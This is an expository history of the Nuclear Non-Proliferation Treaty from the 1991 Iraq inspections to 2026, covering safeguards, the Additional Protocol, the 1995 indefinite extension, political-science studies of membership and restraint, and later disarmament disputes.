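After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered inspections of Iraq's weapons programmes. The inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member for more than twenty years, had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. Under INFCIRC/153, those earlier inspectors had routine access only to the buildings that held declared material.

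Philip Farley's 1967 warning that safeguards would not stop a deliberate secret programme had proved correct. Because inspections followed declared material, the IAEA had also been spending most of its effort on Canada, West Germany and Japan, even though these countries seemed less and less likely to build weapons.

Export controls had failed too. Iraq had bought dual-use goods, which the suppliers' guidelines did not cover, and used them to make equipment it could not have bought openly. Some of the sellers were engineering firms in Germany and elsewhere that had never worked for the nuclear industry.

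The suppliers started meeting again in 1991, and in Warsaw in 1992 they agreed on controls for dual-use goods. If one member of the group refused to sell an item, the others would consult it before selling the same thing. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition for significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, seventeen years after Canada had asked for it. The rule did not cover contracts made before 3 April 1992, and it allowed exceptional sales needed for the safe running of existing plants, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Apart from these exceptions, a country outside the NPT could no longer buy a reactor on easier terms than a country in the treaty. In 1994 the group added that a supplier should refuse any sale it thought would contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer belonged to the treaty.

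### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA could make some improvements under its existing powers. It asked governments to report more than they had to, compared their declarations with published information, and took environmental samples at declared sites, often by wiping dust from a surface. A few uranium particles can show the level of enrichment, so traces of highly enriched uranium in a country that has declared none need explaining.

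North Korea soon showed the limits of those powers. It had joined the NPT in 1985, but when inspections began in 1992, the IAEA's measurements suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1993 the agency used its right to request a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing waste from the separation. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice. Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its nuclear plants in return for a promise of two power reactors.

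Broader access needed new legal authority, so the IAEA's board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. The protocol supplements the safeguards agreement of each state that accepts it.

| | Safeguards agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | nuclear material and the plants that handle it | also uranium mines, nuclear research without material, and the manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuges |
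| Where inspectors can normally go | agreed points in declared plants | also any building on a nuclear site, closed plants, and other places where something in the declarations does not add up |
| Where they can take environmental samples | places they already have a right to enter | also other locations that the agency chooses |

Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site they are already visiting. The host government may cover equipment or restrict movement to protect commercial or military secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

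The agency compares all this with satellite photographs, trade data and scientific articles. Under the older system it mainly checked whether a state's figures were correct, but with the protocol it also tries to establish whether they are complete. This is harder because inspectors cannot prove that nothing is hidden anywhere in a large country, but they can look for the things a secret programme would need. If the protocol had applied to Iraq, the inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter the buildings next door.

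The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude a safeguards agreement, but no member has to accept the Additional Protocol, which came almost thirty years after the treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports that by April 2026, 144 states had a protocol in force and another 12 had signed one but not ratified it. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia still lacked even the basic safeguards agreement.

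### New members after the Cold War

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons while outside the treaty, and in 1989 its government decided to dismantle them. Because it had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, it could join the NPT only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it had to dismantle the weapons first. It joined on 10 July 1991 and publicly disclosed in 1993 that the weapons had existed. The IAEA then had to work out from old plant records whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made.

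The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, although Russia kept control of the launch codes. Russia took over the Soviet Union's place as a nuclear-weapon state, and the other three agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for economic aid and security assurances. Belarus joined the NPT in July 1993, Kazakhstan in February 1994 and Ukraine on 5 December 1994. On the day Ukraine joined, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the security assurances to the three new members.

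The treaty limited the choices these governments could present as respectable, though it did not give them a reason to part with the weapons. Once Russia had taken the Soviet Union's place, the treaty had no category for a second successor state with nuclear weapons. A government that kept its warheads would have had to stay outside the treaty, alongside India, Israel and Pakistan, when it badly needed Western recognition and money.

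China joined in March 1992 and France in August, both as nuclear-weapon states. Joining required little of them, because the treaty's cut-off date had qualified them for that status since 1968 and neither had to give up any weapons. Argentina joined in February 1995. Brazil did not join until 1998, but by 1995 it had accepted a binding ban through the Treaty of Tlatelolco. That year, India, Israel and Pakistan were the only states with nuclear capabilities that had not legally promised restraint.

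### The decision to make the treaty permanent

Article X let the 1995 conference extend the treaty indefinitely, for one more fixed period, or for a series of periods. Choosing one short period might have meant that the treaty ended a few years later.

Italy and West Germany pressed for a limited term in 1967 because they did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons for good. By 1995 neither wanted to leave the treaty. The limited term had become more useful to non-aligned countries that wanted disarmament, because the nuclear powers needed a majority of the members to make the treaty permanent.

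The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995. 175 states took part, and all five nuclear-weapon states attended as members for the first time. The conference also had to review the previous five years. According to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), the nuclear powers had more to report than ever before. The United States said it was dismantling up to 2,000 warheads a year, and Russia said that the arms race had stopped and reversed. Non-aligned delegations replied that stockpiles were still larger than in 1970. Venezuela's delegate said that the words "at an early date" in Article VI could not possibly mean 25 years later.

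Mexico's ambassador reopened the question of whether the United States was transferring control of nuclear weapons when it trained allied pilots to deliver them. The Americans had privately explained this practice to the Soviets in 1967. Several NATO governments quickly denied any breach. The committee's draft report contained eight versions of the paragraph on this subject. Delegates could not agree on what to say about Israel's weapons either, and the conference produced no joint judgement on how well members had kept the treaty.

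The extension was easier, because most members already supported making the treaty permanent. Some non-nuclear states preferred another 25 years, to keep pressure on the nuclear powers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The NPT Review Process*. South Africa, a member for less than four years, proposed attaching principles and a stronger review process to the extension. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, based the final package on that proposal.

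The package consisted of three decisions and a resolution, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies:

- The first decision confirmed a review conference every five years, with a preparatory meeting of about ten working days in each of the three years before it.
- The second set out principles and objectives. It called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, immediate talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. It also endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply.
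- The third extended the treaty indefinitely.
- The resolution, sponsored by Russia, Britain and the United States, called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It asked every state in the region "without exception" to join the NPT, which avoided naming Israel.

The nuclear powers had also given new security assurances before the conference. Six days before it opened, the Security Council adopted Resolution 984, which took note of statements by all five. Unlike the 1968 resolution, it covered promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members as well as promises of help. Only China's promise not to use them was unconditional. Under the second decision, further steps "could take the form" of a binding agreement, but nobody was committed to negotiating one.

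The members adopted the extension without a vote. The decision states that the treaty shall continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that outcome, so governments that disliked it did not have to endorse it or be counted against it. The decision emphasises the other two but does not make the extension depend on their fulfilment. The treaty would stay in force even if the nuclear powers missed the date for the test ban or never opened talks on fissile material.

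According to BASIC's *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026), supporters described the exchange as "permanence with accountability". Non-nuclear states gave up some of their leverage and got better opportunities to question the nuclear powers. With another 25-year term, the nuclear powers would have needed votes again in 2020. It is hard to know how much leverage that would have given the non-nuclear states, because most of them could not very convincingly threaten to let the treaty lapse when that would also have freed their neighbours to build bombs. A state could still withdraw on its own, but the members had no further date at which they could jointly refuse to continue.

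## What studies say about why states joined and whether the treaty restrained them

By 1995 almost all governments had agreed under the NPT to give up a potentially valuable weapon in return for loosely worded promises. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, calls this success surprising. Few specialists had expected it, and in 1982 American intelligence agencies wrote that the system built around the treaty "clearly is in trouble". Researchers have since tried to explain why so many countries joined and to measure whether joining restrained any of them. The two questions are connected because a country that never wanted the bomb loses little by signing.

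### Verdier's model of who joins

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the treaty as a deal in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain compensate other countries for not building nuclear weapons. Verdier assumes that the three powers act as a single player and that each other country worries about one local rival, as Argentina worried about Brazil.

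In the model, z is the intensity of the rivalry, meaning how much a country gains and its rival loses if it alone has the bomb. Building the bomb costs c. If neither country builds, both score 0. If only one builds, it scores z − c and the other scores −z. If both build, their advantages cancel out and each scores −c. Building therefore changes a country's score by z − c whatever its rival does. If z is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and both end up worse off than if neither had.

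The founders change the scores by giving a reward, a, to countries that join and disarm, and by imposing a penalty, d, on countries that stay out. The reward might be reactor fuel and technology, and the penalty might be losing access to them. A country joins if

a ≥ z − c − d

Suppose, for illustration, that weapons cost 3, the penalty for staying out is 2, and the treaty offers every country a reward of 1.

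| Rivalry (z) | Smallest reward the country would accept (z − 3 − 2) | What happens when the treaty offers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | it joins, and would have joined for nothing |
| 6 | 1 | it just joins |
| 8 | 3 | it joins only if a separate deal adds 2 |
| 12 | 7 | it stays out unless a separate deal adds 6 |

The founders could win over the country with a rivalry of 8 by raising the treaty's reward to 3, but they would then have to give 3 to every member, including those that would have joined for nothing. They would give up less by making a separate deal with that country, as long as the deal is not too hard to negotiate. The country with a rivalry of 12 would need a reward of 7 to join. If its restraint is worth 5 to the founders, they will leave it outside and impose the penalty.

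Verdier thinks the superpowers never wrote a general security guarantee into the treaty because most members were willing to sign without one. The United States also had more immediate worries, about the Senate and about being drawn into a war, which made it harder to offer everybody a guarantee.

Getting a country to join does not ensure that it complies. Let q be the chance that a cheat escapes detection, and s the punishment if inspectors catch it, in which case it also loses the reward. A member keeps its promise if

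a ≥ (z − c) / (1 − q) − s

For the country with a rivalry of 6 and a reward of 1, the punishment must be at least 5 if inspectors have an even chance of catching it cheating, and at least 14 if they have a one-in-five chance. Better inspection can therefore replace some of the punishment.

In the model, a harsher penalty for staying out also requires a harsher punishment for cheating. If the founders raise d from 2 to 4, the country with a rivalry of 8 will join for the common reward of 1. But it wants the bomb more than the earlier members did, so if cheating has an even chance of being detected, the punishment has to rise from 5 to 9. Pressure can bring reluctant members into a treaty, and inspectors then have to watch them more closely.

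Verdier gives examples of countries for each outcome. He argues that Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly because they were at peace with their neighbours and wanted American fuel for research reactors. Sweden had more to give up, as its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that it could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He said Sweden had no wish to do so, but that much depended on whether West Germany got them.

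Some countries needed separate deals, including American allies such as South Korea, which gave up its French reprocessing plant under American threats but also got a promise that American troops would stay. India wanted the nuclear powers to disarm. Verdier argues that serious disarmament would have made their guarantees to other countries less credible, so the superpowers could not have met India's demand without risking the membership of countries that relied on their protection.

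### The test on membership data

If the model is right, countries with dangerous neighbours and countries rich enough to afford a bomb should join late or never, while countries under a superpower's protection should join sooner. Verdier tested this with a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which countries still outside the treaty ratify it. His main version excludes the five recognised nuclear powers and covers 157 countries, 151 of which ratified.

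| Factor | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with another state | −41% |
| Superpower defence guarantee, other than through the Rio Pact | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact | −57% |
| US aid per person, one standard deviation above average | +4% |
| Income per person, one standard deviation above average | −35% |
| Population, one standard deviation above average | −23% |
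| The years 1991 to 2002 | +131% |
| The years 1977 to 1991, in a separate version | −50% |

The results for rivalry and guarantees fit the theory, but they depend on how the model handles Latin America. In Verdier's first version, neither had a statistically significant effect. Both became significant after he separated out the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, whose members joined the NPT unusually slowly. He says he has no ready explanation for this beyond a "love-hate relation" with the United States. The pattern is more puzzling because four of his six examples of eager joiners are Latin American. The region may have been slow partly because it already had the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made joining the NPT less urgent.

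Verdier attributes the slow growth in the treaty's membership from 1977 to 1991 to a breakdown in cooperation among its founders and other nuclear exporters. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had stopped meeting, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the United States became more lenient with countries it was supposed to punish. The Carter administration exempted India from sanctions, and the Reagan administration kept up full military aid to Pakistan. Verdier argues that fewer countries joined because the penalty for staying out was weaker.

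This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A variable that marks a fifteen-year period also captures everything else that was different about those years. The faster rate after 1991 also coincides with the break-up of the Soviet Union, which created new states that soon had to decide whether to join. The formal model implies the opposite, because founders who lose more by punishing outsiders should want fewer outsiders and try harder to bring them in. Verdier gets his prediction by assuming that the rewards had been fixed earlier and that the founders did not raise them.

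He also writes that the countries that joined in the 1990s, except perhaps some former Soviet republics, received nothing beyond what the treaty offered. But earlier in the article he says American diplomacy played an important part in South Africa's decision to disarm. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a government joined on the standard terms or privately got something extra.

### Why the superpowers worked together

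The treaty's two main founders, the United States and the Soviet Union, were enemies, although Verdier makes the convenient assumption of a single buyer. If the United States had punished a country for seeking the bomb, the Soviet Union could have offered that country protection and gained an ally. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, tries to explain why this did not happen.

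Coe and Vaynman argue that two common accounts of the NPT are each incomplete without the other. One describes a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly gave up the bomb in return for benefits and for their neighbours' restraint. The other describes a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everybody else. A bargain alone would not have stopped the governments that wanted nuclear weapons whatever their neighbours did. The superpowers could coerce a few such governments but not dozens, so most countries had to comply willingly. Those countries were readier to comply if they expected the superpowers to deal with the rest.

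Both superpowers had to take part, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither could exploit the other's restraint. According to Coe and Vaynman, they could have promoted a treaty as early as the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. They changed their minds after France and China became difficult allies once they were on the way to becoming nuclear powers. Coe and Vaynman call the cooperation that followed "collusion" because the two governments agreed to it privately, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden.

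They use evidence from the negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. They report that the reactions match their predictions, and conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. The data can show whether Washington and Moscow acted together against a suspected programme, but how much proliferation this prevented has to be inferred from the theory. The public record of reactions is also incomplete, because American officials have sometimes kept quiet about other countries' weapons work for fear that publicity would weaken the rules.

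Francis Gavin, a historian of nuclear policy, gives the United States a larger role. He argues that since 1945 it has pursued "strategies of inhibition" to keep other countries from getting independent nuclear forces and to limit the damage when they do. He ranks this alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening markets as a main aim of American foreign policy. The United States used treaties, sanctions, threats, and reassurance through alliances. It used them on friends as well as enemies, and in Gavin's view mostly out of self-interest.

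American efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons could continue after a country had the bomb. A study by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller examined American policy towards Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. In each case the United States failed to stop the weapons programme, then sought an understanding that the country would not test a weapon or announce that it had one. An undeclared bomb gave neighbouring countries less reason to build their own and did less harm to the treaty.

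Four scholars reviewed this work in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), and most found it persuasive, with reservations. Julia Macdonald noted that Gavin's list of inhibiting policies included civilian nuclear cooperation and the stationing of American nuclear weapons on allied territory. As the list grows, it becomes harder to say what would count against the argument. Elisabeth Roehrlich pointed out that officials had an interest in making American policy look consistent. In its papers, the Johnson administration claimed that every American government since the war had tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and left out Atoms for Peace.

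American policy did waver. Kissinger secretly advised Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify the NPT, because he wanted China to remain unsure of Japan's intentions. He changed the advice only after India's test. Hal Brands, another of the reviewers, quoted Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, as saying that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

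The historian Leopoldo Nuti makes the more basic objection that Gavin, Coe and Vaynman all treat non-proliferation too much as a cause, when it was partly a result of a larger strategic change. As long as Soviet weapons could not easily reach American cities, the United States could afford to station missiles in Europe and give allies some say over them. Once the Soviet Union could strike back, any ally with that say might draw the United States into a war that would destroy it. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made the danger plain. Washington then wanted central control of its weapons and a stable settlement with Moscow, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons served both purposes.

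Nuti also doubts that trouble with China changed Soviet policy. He argues that Moscow's main worry was always Germany, and that worsening relations with China increased its need for quiet in Europe. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai that quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations, who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that even an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. The Soviet Union refrained from criticising India's 1974 test, which Nuti attributes partly to West Germany having already signed and ratified the treaty. West Germany had signed but did not ratify until 1975, though Moscow already had less reason to worry by the time of the test.

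The negotiating record supports Nuti's argument about Germany. Soviet diplomats spent years attacking the multilateral force and very little time on how an independent French or Chinese arsenal might affect alliances. The record supports his argument about parity less well. The United States at first responded to Sputnik by expanding nuclear sharing with its allies. Vulnerability gave Washington a reason to strengthen ties with its allies as well as a reason to keep nuclear weapons from them. Washington settled on withholding the weapons only after the crises of the early 1960s, the Chinese test and the failure of the multilateral force.

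The disagreement affects how long such cooperation is likely to last. If Coe and Vaynman are right, two rivals can keep enforcing the rules as long as neither wants its allies to have nuclear weapons, even when they agree on little else. Enforcement is less reliable if Nuti is right, because it depends on the rest of their relationship and slips whenever something more urgent comes up. Petrovics (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, argues that the superpowers still have good reason to cooperate, but warns that a three-way arms race gives other states new incentives to arm.

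### Did membership change what countries did?

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the case that the treaty restrains its members. Inspections show governments what their neighbours are doing and make cheating riskier, and domestic politics can also help keep a government to its commitments. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and it tested its weapons after leaving. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

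Statistical studies have not settled whether the treaty reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the second part of the same review, cites a count of thirteen such studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Governments hide weapons programmes, so researchers often disagree about when one began or ended. Very few countries have built a bomb, so reclassifying two or three cases can change a study's result.

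The main difficulty in measuring the treaty's effect is that countries chose whether to join, and those with no interest in nuclear weapons were the most likely to sign. Members would therefore have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. Drug trials avoid this problem by assigning patients at random, but countries were not assigned to the NPT that way, so more data would not solve it.

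An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have never wanted the bomb and 20 want it. All 80 join the treaty, along with 10 of the 20. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect, so half of the countries that want the bomb start a programme, among signatories and non-signatories alike.

| | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Never wanted the bomb | 80 | 0 |
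| Wanted the bomb | 10 | 10 |
| Started a programme | 5 | 5 |
| Share with a programme | 5.6% | 50% |

In this example, outsiders are nine times as likely as members to start a programme, even though the treaty has stopped nobody. Ten members and ten outsiders wanted the bomb, and five in each group started a programme. A researcher who could see what each government wanted would compare these two groups and correctly conclude that the treaty made no difference.

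Real governments do not reveal what they want. CSIS describes three ways a country might have joined the treaty. It may never have been interested in the bomb. It may have wanted the bomb but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to get nuclear technology. Or one government may have joined sincerely and a later one regretted it. All three cases look the same in the data, and governments in the last two have good reason to appear uninterested in the bomb.

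Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* examines this sorting among the 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States that were involved in military conflicts or had their own nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify the zone treaties. Verdier similarly found that rivalry and wealth slowed ratification of the NPT. He concludes that joining the treaty and forgoing the bomb can be seen as a single decision. If he is right, a simple comparison of members with non-members provides almost no evidence about the treaty's own effect.

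Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to address this problem in a 2016 article. They treated each country in each year as a separate observation and estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. Then they paired observations of members with observations of non-members that looked similar on their measures. If those measures capture how much a government wants the bomb, comparing the pairs shows roughly what effect membership had.

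One statistical study estimated that the chance of a country seeking nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members of the treaty and 1.14 per cent for members. Members were also less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far to whether the treaty restrained states, but doubts that anyone can fully isolate its effect.

The main weakness of Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is that factors they could not measure, such as leaders' ambitions, may bias it. Two countries can have similar wealth, neighbours and alliances but leaders with very different ambitions, and a leader who wants the bomb will try to hide it. Their checks suggest that hidden factors would have to be quite powerful to reverse the result, though weaker ones could shrink it. The bias could also make the treaty look less effective than it is, if governments join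 as cover for secret programmes. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea were all members when, by Verdier's account, they began to break their obligations.

Matching pairs also misses one of the treaty's intended effects. A country that stays out may still forgo nuclear weapons because its neighbours have joined and submitted to inspection. Its restraint then narrows the measured gap between members and non-members, even though the treaty helped cause it. And because hardly any outsiders were left by the late 1990s, the comparison has to rely heavily on earlier decades and a few atypical later holdouts.

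Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke looked directly for a wider effect in 2007. They found that members were less likely to develop nuclear weapons, but that growth in the treaty's total membership did not change how likely individual countries were to do so. They doubted that international agreements change how states in general behave. Verdier thought they had dismissed the regime too quickly. Jo and Gartzke credited much of the restraint to security guarantees, which they regarded as ordinary power politics, but Verdier saw the guarantees as one of the means the superpowers used to make the regime work.

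The evidence suggests that the treaty did restrain states, but less than the raw figures imply. Membership probably made little difference to Mexico or Senegal. It made more difference to countries that had a weapons programme or could easily have started one. For those countries, the best evidence comes from their individual histories rather than from averages across countries.

### Guarantees, sanctions and norms

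Security guarantees best explain why countries with a real reason to want the bomb accepted the treaty anyway. Verdier estimated that they had a large effect, making the rate of ratification 71 per cent faster, and West Germany and Japan both joined under American protection. Brands asked how much of the effect came from the guarantee and how much from the American troops who made it believable. South Korea's case suggests that the troops mattered, since it began its secret nuclear weapons programme when they were leaving, while the alliance remained in force. Guarantees cannot explain why Sweden, which had none, gave up its nuclear weapons research, and they did not stop Britain and France from building bombs as NATO members.

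Verdier also argues that states pursue nuclear weapons harder when they lose confidence in a security guarantee. As Soviet promises lost credibility in the late 1980s, he writes, North Korea, Iraq and Iran sped up their nuclear programmes. Iraq is an awkward example, because he elsewhere traces its secret programme to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

Sanctions explain the restraint of countries that depended on the state threatening to impose them, such as South Korea and Taiwan. They worked less well on Pakistan, especially after 1979, when the United States needed its help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Kaplow (2015) finds that the punishing state nearly always decides for itself whether to enforce the rules, so similar violations meet different responses. He argues that enforcers judge whether punishment would change a violator's behaviour by looking for signs of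 what it wants, including which other non-proliferation agreements it has joined. This selective enforcement makes the record of sanctions hard to interpret. Looking only at sanctions that were imposed also makes them seem less effective than they are, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

Norms have less statistical support as an explanation for joining. If governments signed because everybody else was signing, the rate of ratification should have risen as membership grew, but Verdier found no sign that it did. Countries did tend to join sooner when their neighbours had joined. This could reflect regional peer pressure, but it also fits the prisoner's dilemma, because giving up the bomb is safer when a rival has done the same.

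The norm probably matters more after a country has joined, especially when its leadership changes. Without the treaty, a new government that wants the bomb could start work without breaking any promise. Under the treaty, it inherits a promise not to build one, along with inspectors and officials who are used to working with them. It can cheat and risk discovery, or it can expel the inspectors and reveal its intentions to every country that might try to stop it.

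## Disputes over unequal duties and broken promises, 1995 to 2026

After the 1995 extension, many non-nuclear members believed that the nuclear powers had promised to disarm and were not doing so. They pressed this complaint at review conferences, in court and, from 2017, through a treaty of their own.

### The duty to disarm

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. On 8 July 1996 the judges split seven to seven on the main question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court held that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, but it could not say whether this was still true in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The General Assembly had not asked about Article VI, but the judges held unanimously that it requires states both to pursue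 disarmament negotiations in good faith and to bring them to a conclusion.

The treaty's text requires only an effort to negotiate disarmament, and the nuclear powers pointed out that the court's advisory opinion did not bind them. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sought a binding judgment by suing all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so only the cases against them went forward. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three because they found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The president's casting vote again decided the British case.

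The members came closest to a common programme in May 2000, when the review conference agreed on thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition, seven countries including Brazil, Egypt, Ireland and Mexico, negotiated the most important wording directly with the five nuclear powers.

| Promise made in 2000 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals | no date and no talks on elimination |
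| early entry into force of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests | not in force; the United States never ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 |
| a treaty within five years to end production of fissile material for weapons | negotiations have not begun |
| bring START II, a US-Russian treaty on long-range weapons, into force and preserve the 1972 limits on missile defence | the United States abandoned the missile defence limits in 2002, and START II never took effect |
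| further cuts, including unilateral ones | large American and Russian cuts, while China's arsenal grew |

President George W. Bush, who took office eight months later, opposed several of the steps. His officials would not reaffirm them at the 2005 conference, which produced no agreed text on substance. The United States changed course under President Barack Obama, and in 2010 the members adopted a plan of 64 actions. No review conference has agreed on a substantive document since.

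The nuclear-weapon states defend themselves by citing the wording of Article VI and the fall in the number of weapons. The article contains no timetable and binds every member, so in their view progress depends on security conditions that other countries help to create. The two superpowers had 57,000 weapons at the end of the Cold War. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that all nine nuclear-armed states together had 12,187 in January 2026, nearly four-fifths fewer.

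That reduction is real, and many critics of the nuclear powers pass over it too quickly. But the United States and Russia made most of the cuts because they no longer expected to fight each other, and they agreed on them in bilateral treaties, so it is hard to credit Article VI with much of the reduction. If the cuts depended on good relations, the article also gave little protection against a reversal when relations got worse.

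### The ban treaty of 2017

Governments that had lost patience with the review conferences held meetings in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, food supplies and the climate. The meetings led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted at the United Nations on 7 July 2017. The Netherlands voted against it, Singapore abstained, and the nuclear-armed states did not take part. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 members.

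The ban treaty sets the same prohibitions for all its members. Each promises not to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and not to let another country station them on its territory. A nuclear-armed state can join after destroying its weapons or by accepting a plan with deadlines for destroying them. Supporters regard the treaty as one of the "effective measures" that the NPT's Article VI requires all parties to negotiate.

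The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they would never join. They argued that the ban ignored why countries rely on nuclear deterrence and would divide the NPT's members. They also objected to the ban's inspection rules, which let a non-nuclear state join without accepting the Additional Protocol. No NATO member has joined, and neither has Japan, which relies on American protection.

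The ban has not removed any warheads, since every member had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT. No state has left the NPT because of the ban, despite fears that it would draw countries away from the older treaty.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. Russia stopped taking part in inspections in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* reports his warning that abandoning New START's legacy would harm the aims of the NPT. The White House press secretary said the offer sounded "pretty good", but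 the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

The United States argues that a treaty between two countries no longer fits a world with three large nuclear powers. China has about 620 warheads by SIPRI's estimate and is adding to them faster than any other country. The United States has also accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. China answers that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. Its delegate told the review conference in April 2026 that the American proposal for multilateral talks tried to shift responsibility onto others, and that China had "no interest" in such talks. Russia and the United States still hold about 83 per cent of all usable warheads, and even if China passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either of them.

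The long decline in the number of nuclear warheads is probably about to end. The total still fell slightly during 2025, because it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. But Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles, which exclude these warheads, grew by about 130, to 9,745. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and ended publication of their number. Britain, which has already stopped publishing its figure, plans to raise its warhead ceiling.

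On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents discussed nuclear weapons at a summit in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022.

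When governments negotiate and fail, each can claim to have complied with Article VI. That defence is weaker in 2026, when no negotiations are taking place. The United States can still say that it proposed talks, Russia that it offered to keep the limits, and China that the other two should go first.

### India's exemption

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The UN Security Council condemned the tests and declared that neither country could become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. In 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear trade anyway. The trade required the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards barred such sales.

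The group agreed to an exemption for India on 6 September 2008. India kept its weapons and the reactors that supplied material for them, but it promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open 14 of its 22 power reactors to IAEA inspection, accept a version of the Additional Protocol and continue its halt on nuclear testing.

Supporters argued that India had never broken the treaty or sold its bomb technology. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, welcomed the chance to inspect more of India's plants. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand opposed the deal almost to the end. Critics objected that India had little uranium of its own, so imported fuel for its power stations would free domestic uranium for bombs. They also thought it unfair that a country which had refused the treaty could now buy reactors on nearly the same terms as a member while keeping its arsenal.

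Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China still sold it more reactors, claiming that an agreement made before China joined the group covered them. Since 2009 Pakistan has also blocked talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, arguing in part that the exemption lets India build up a larger stock.

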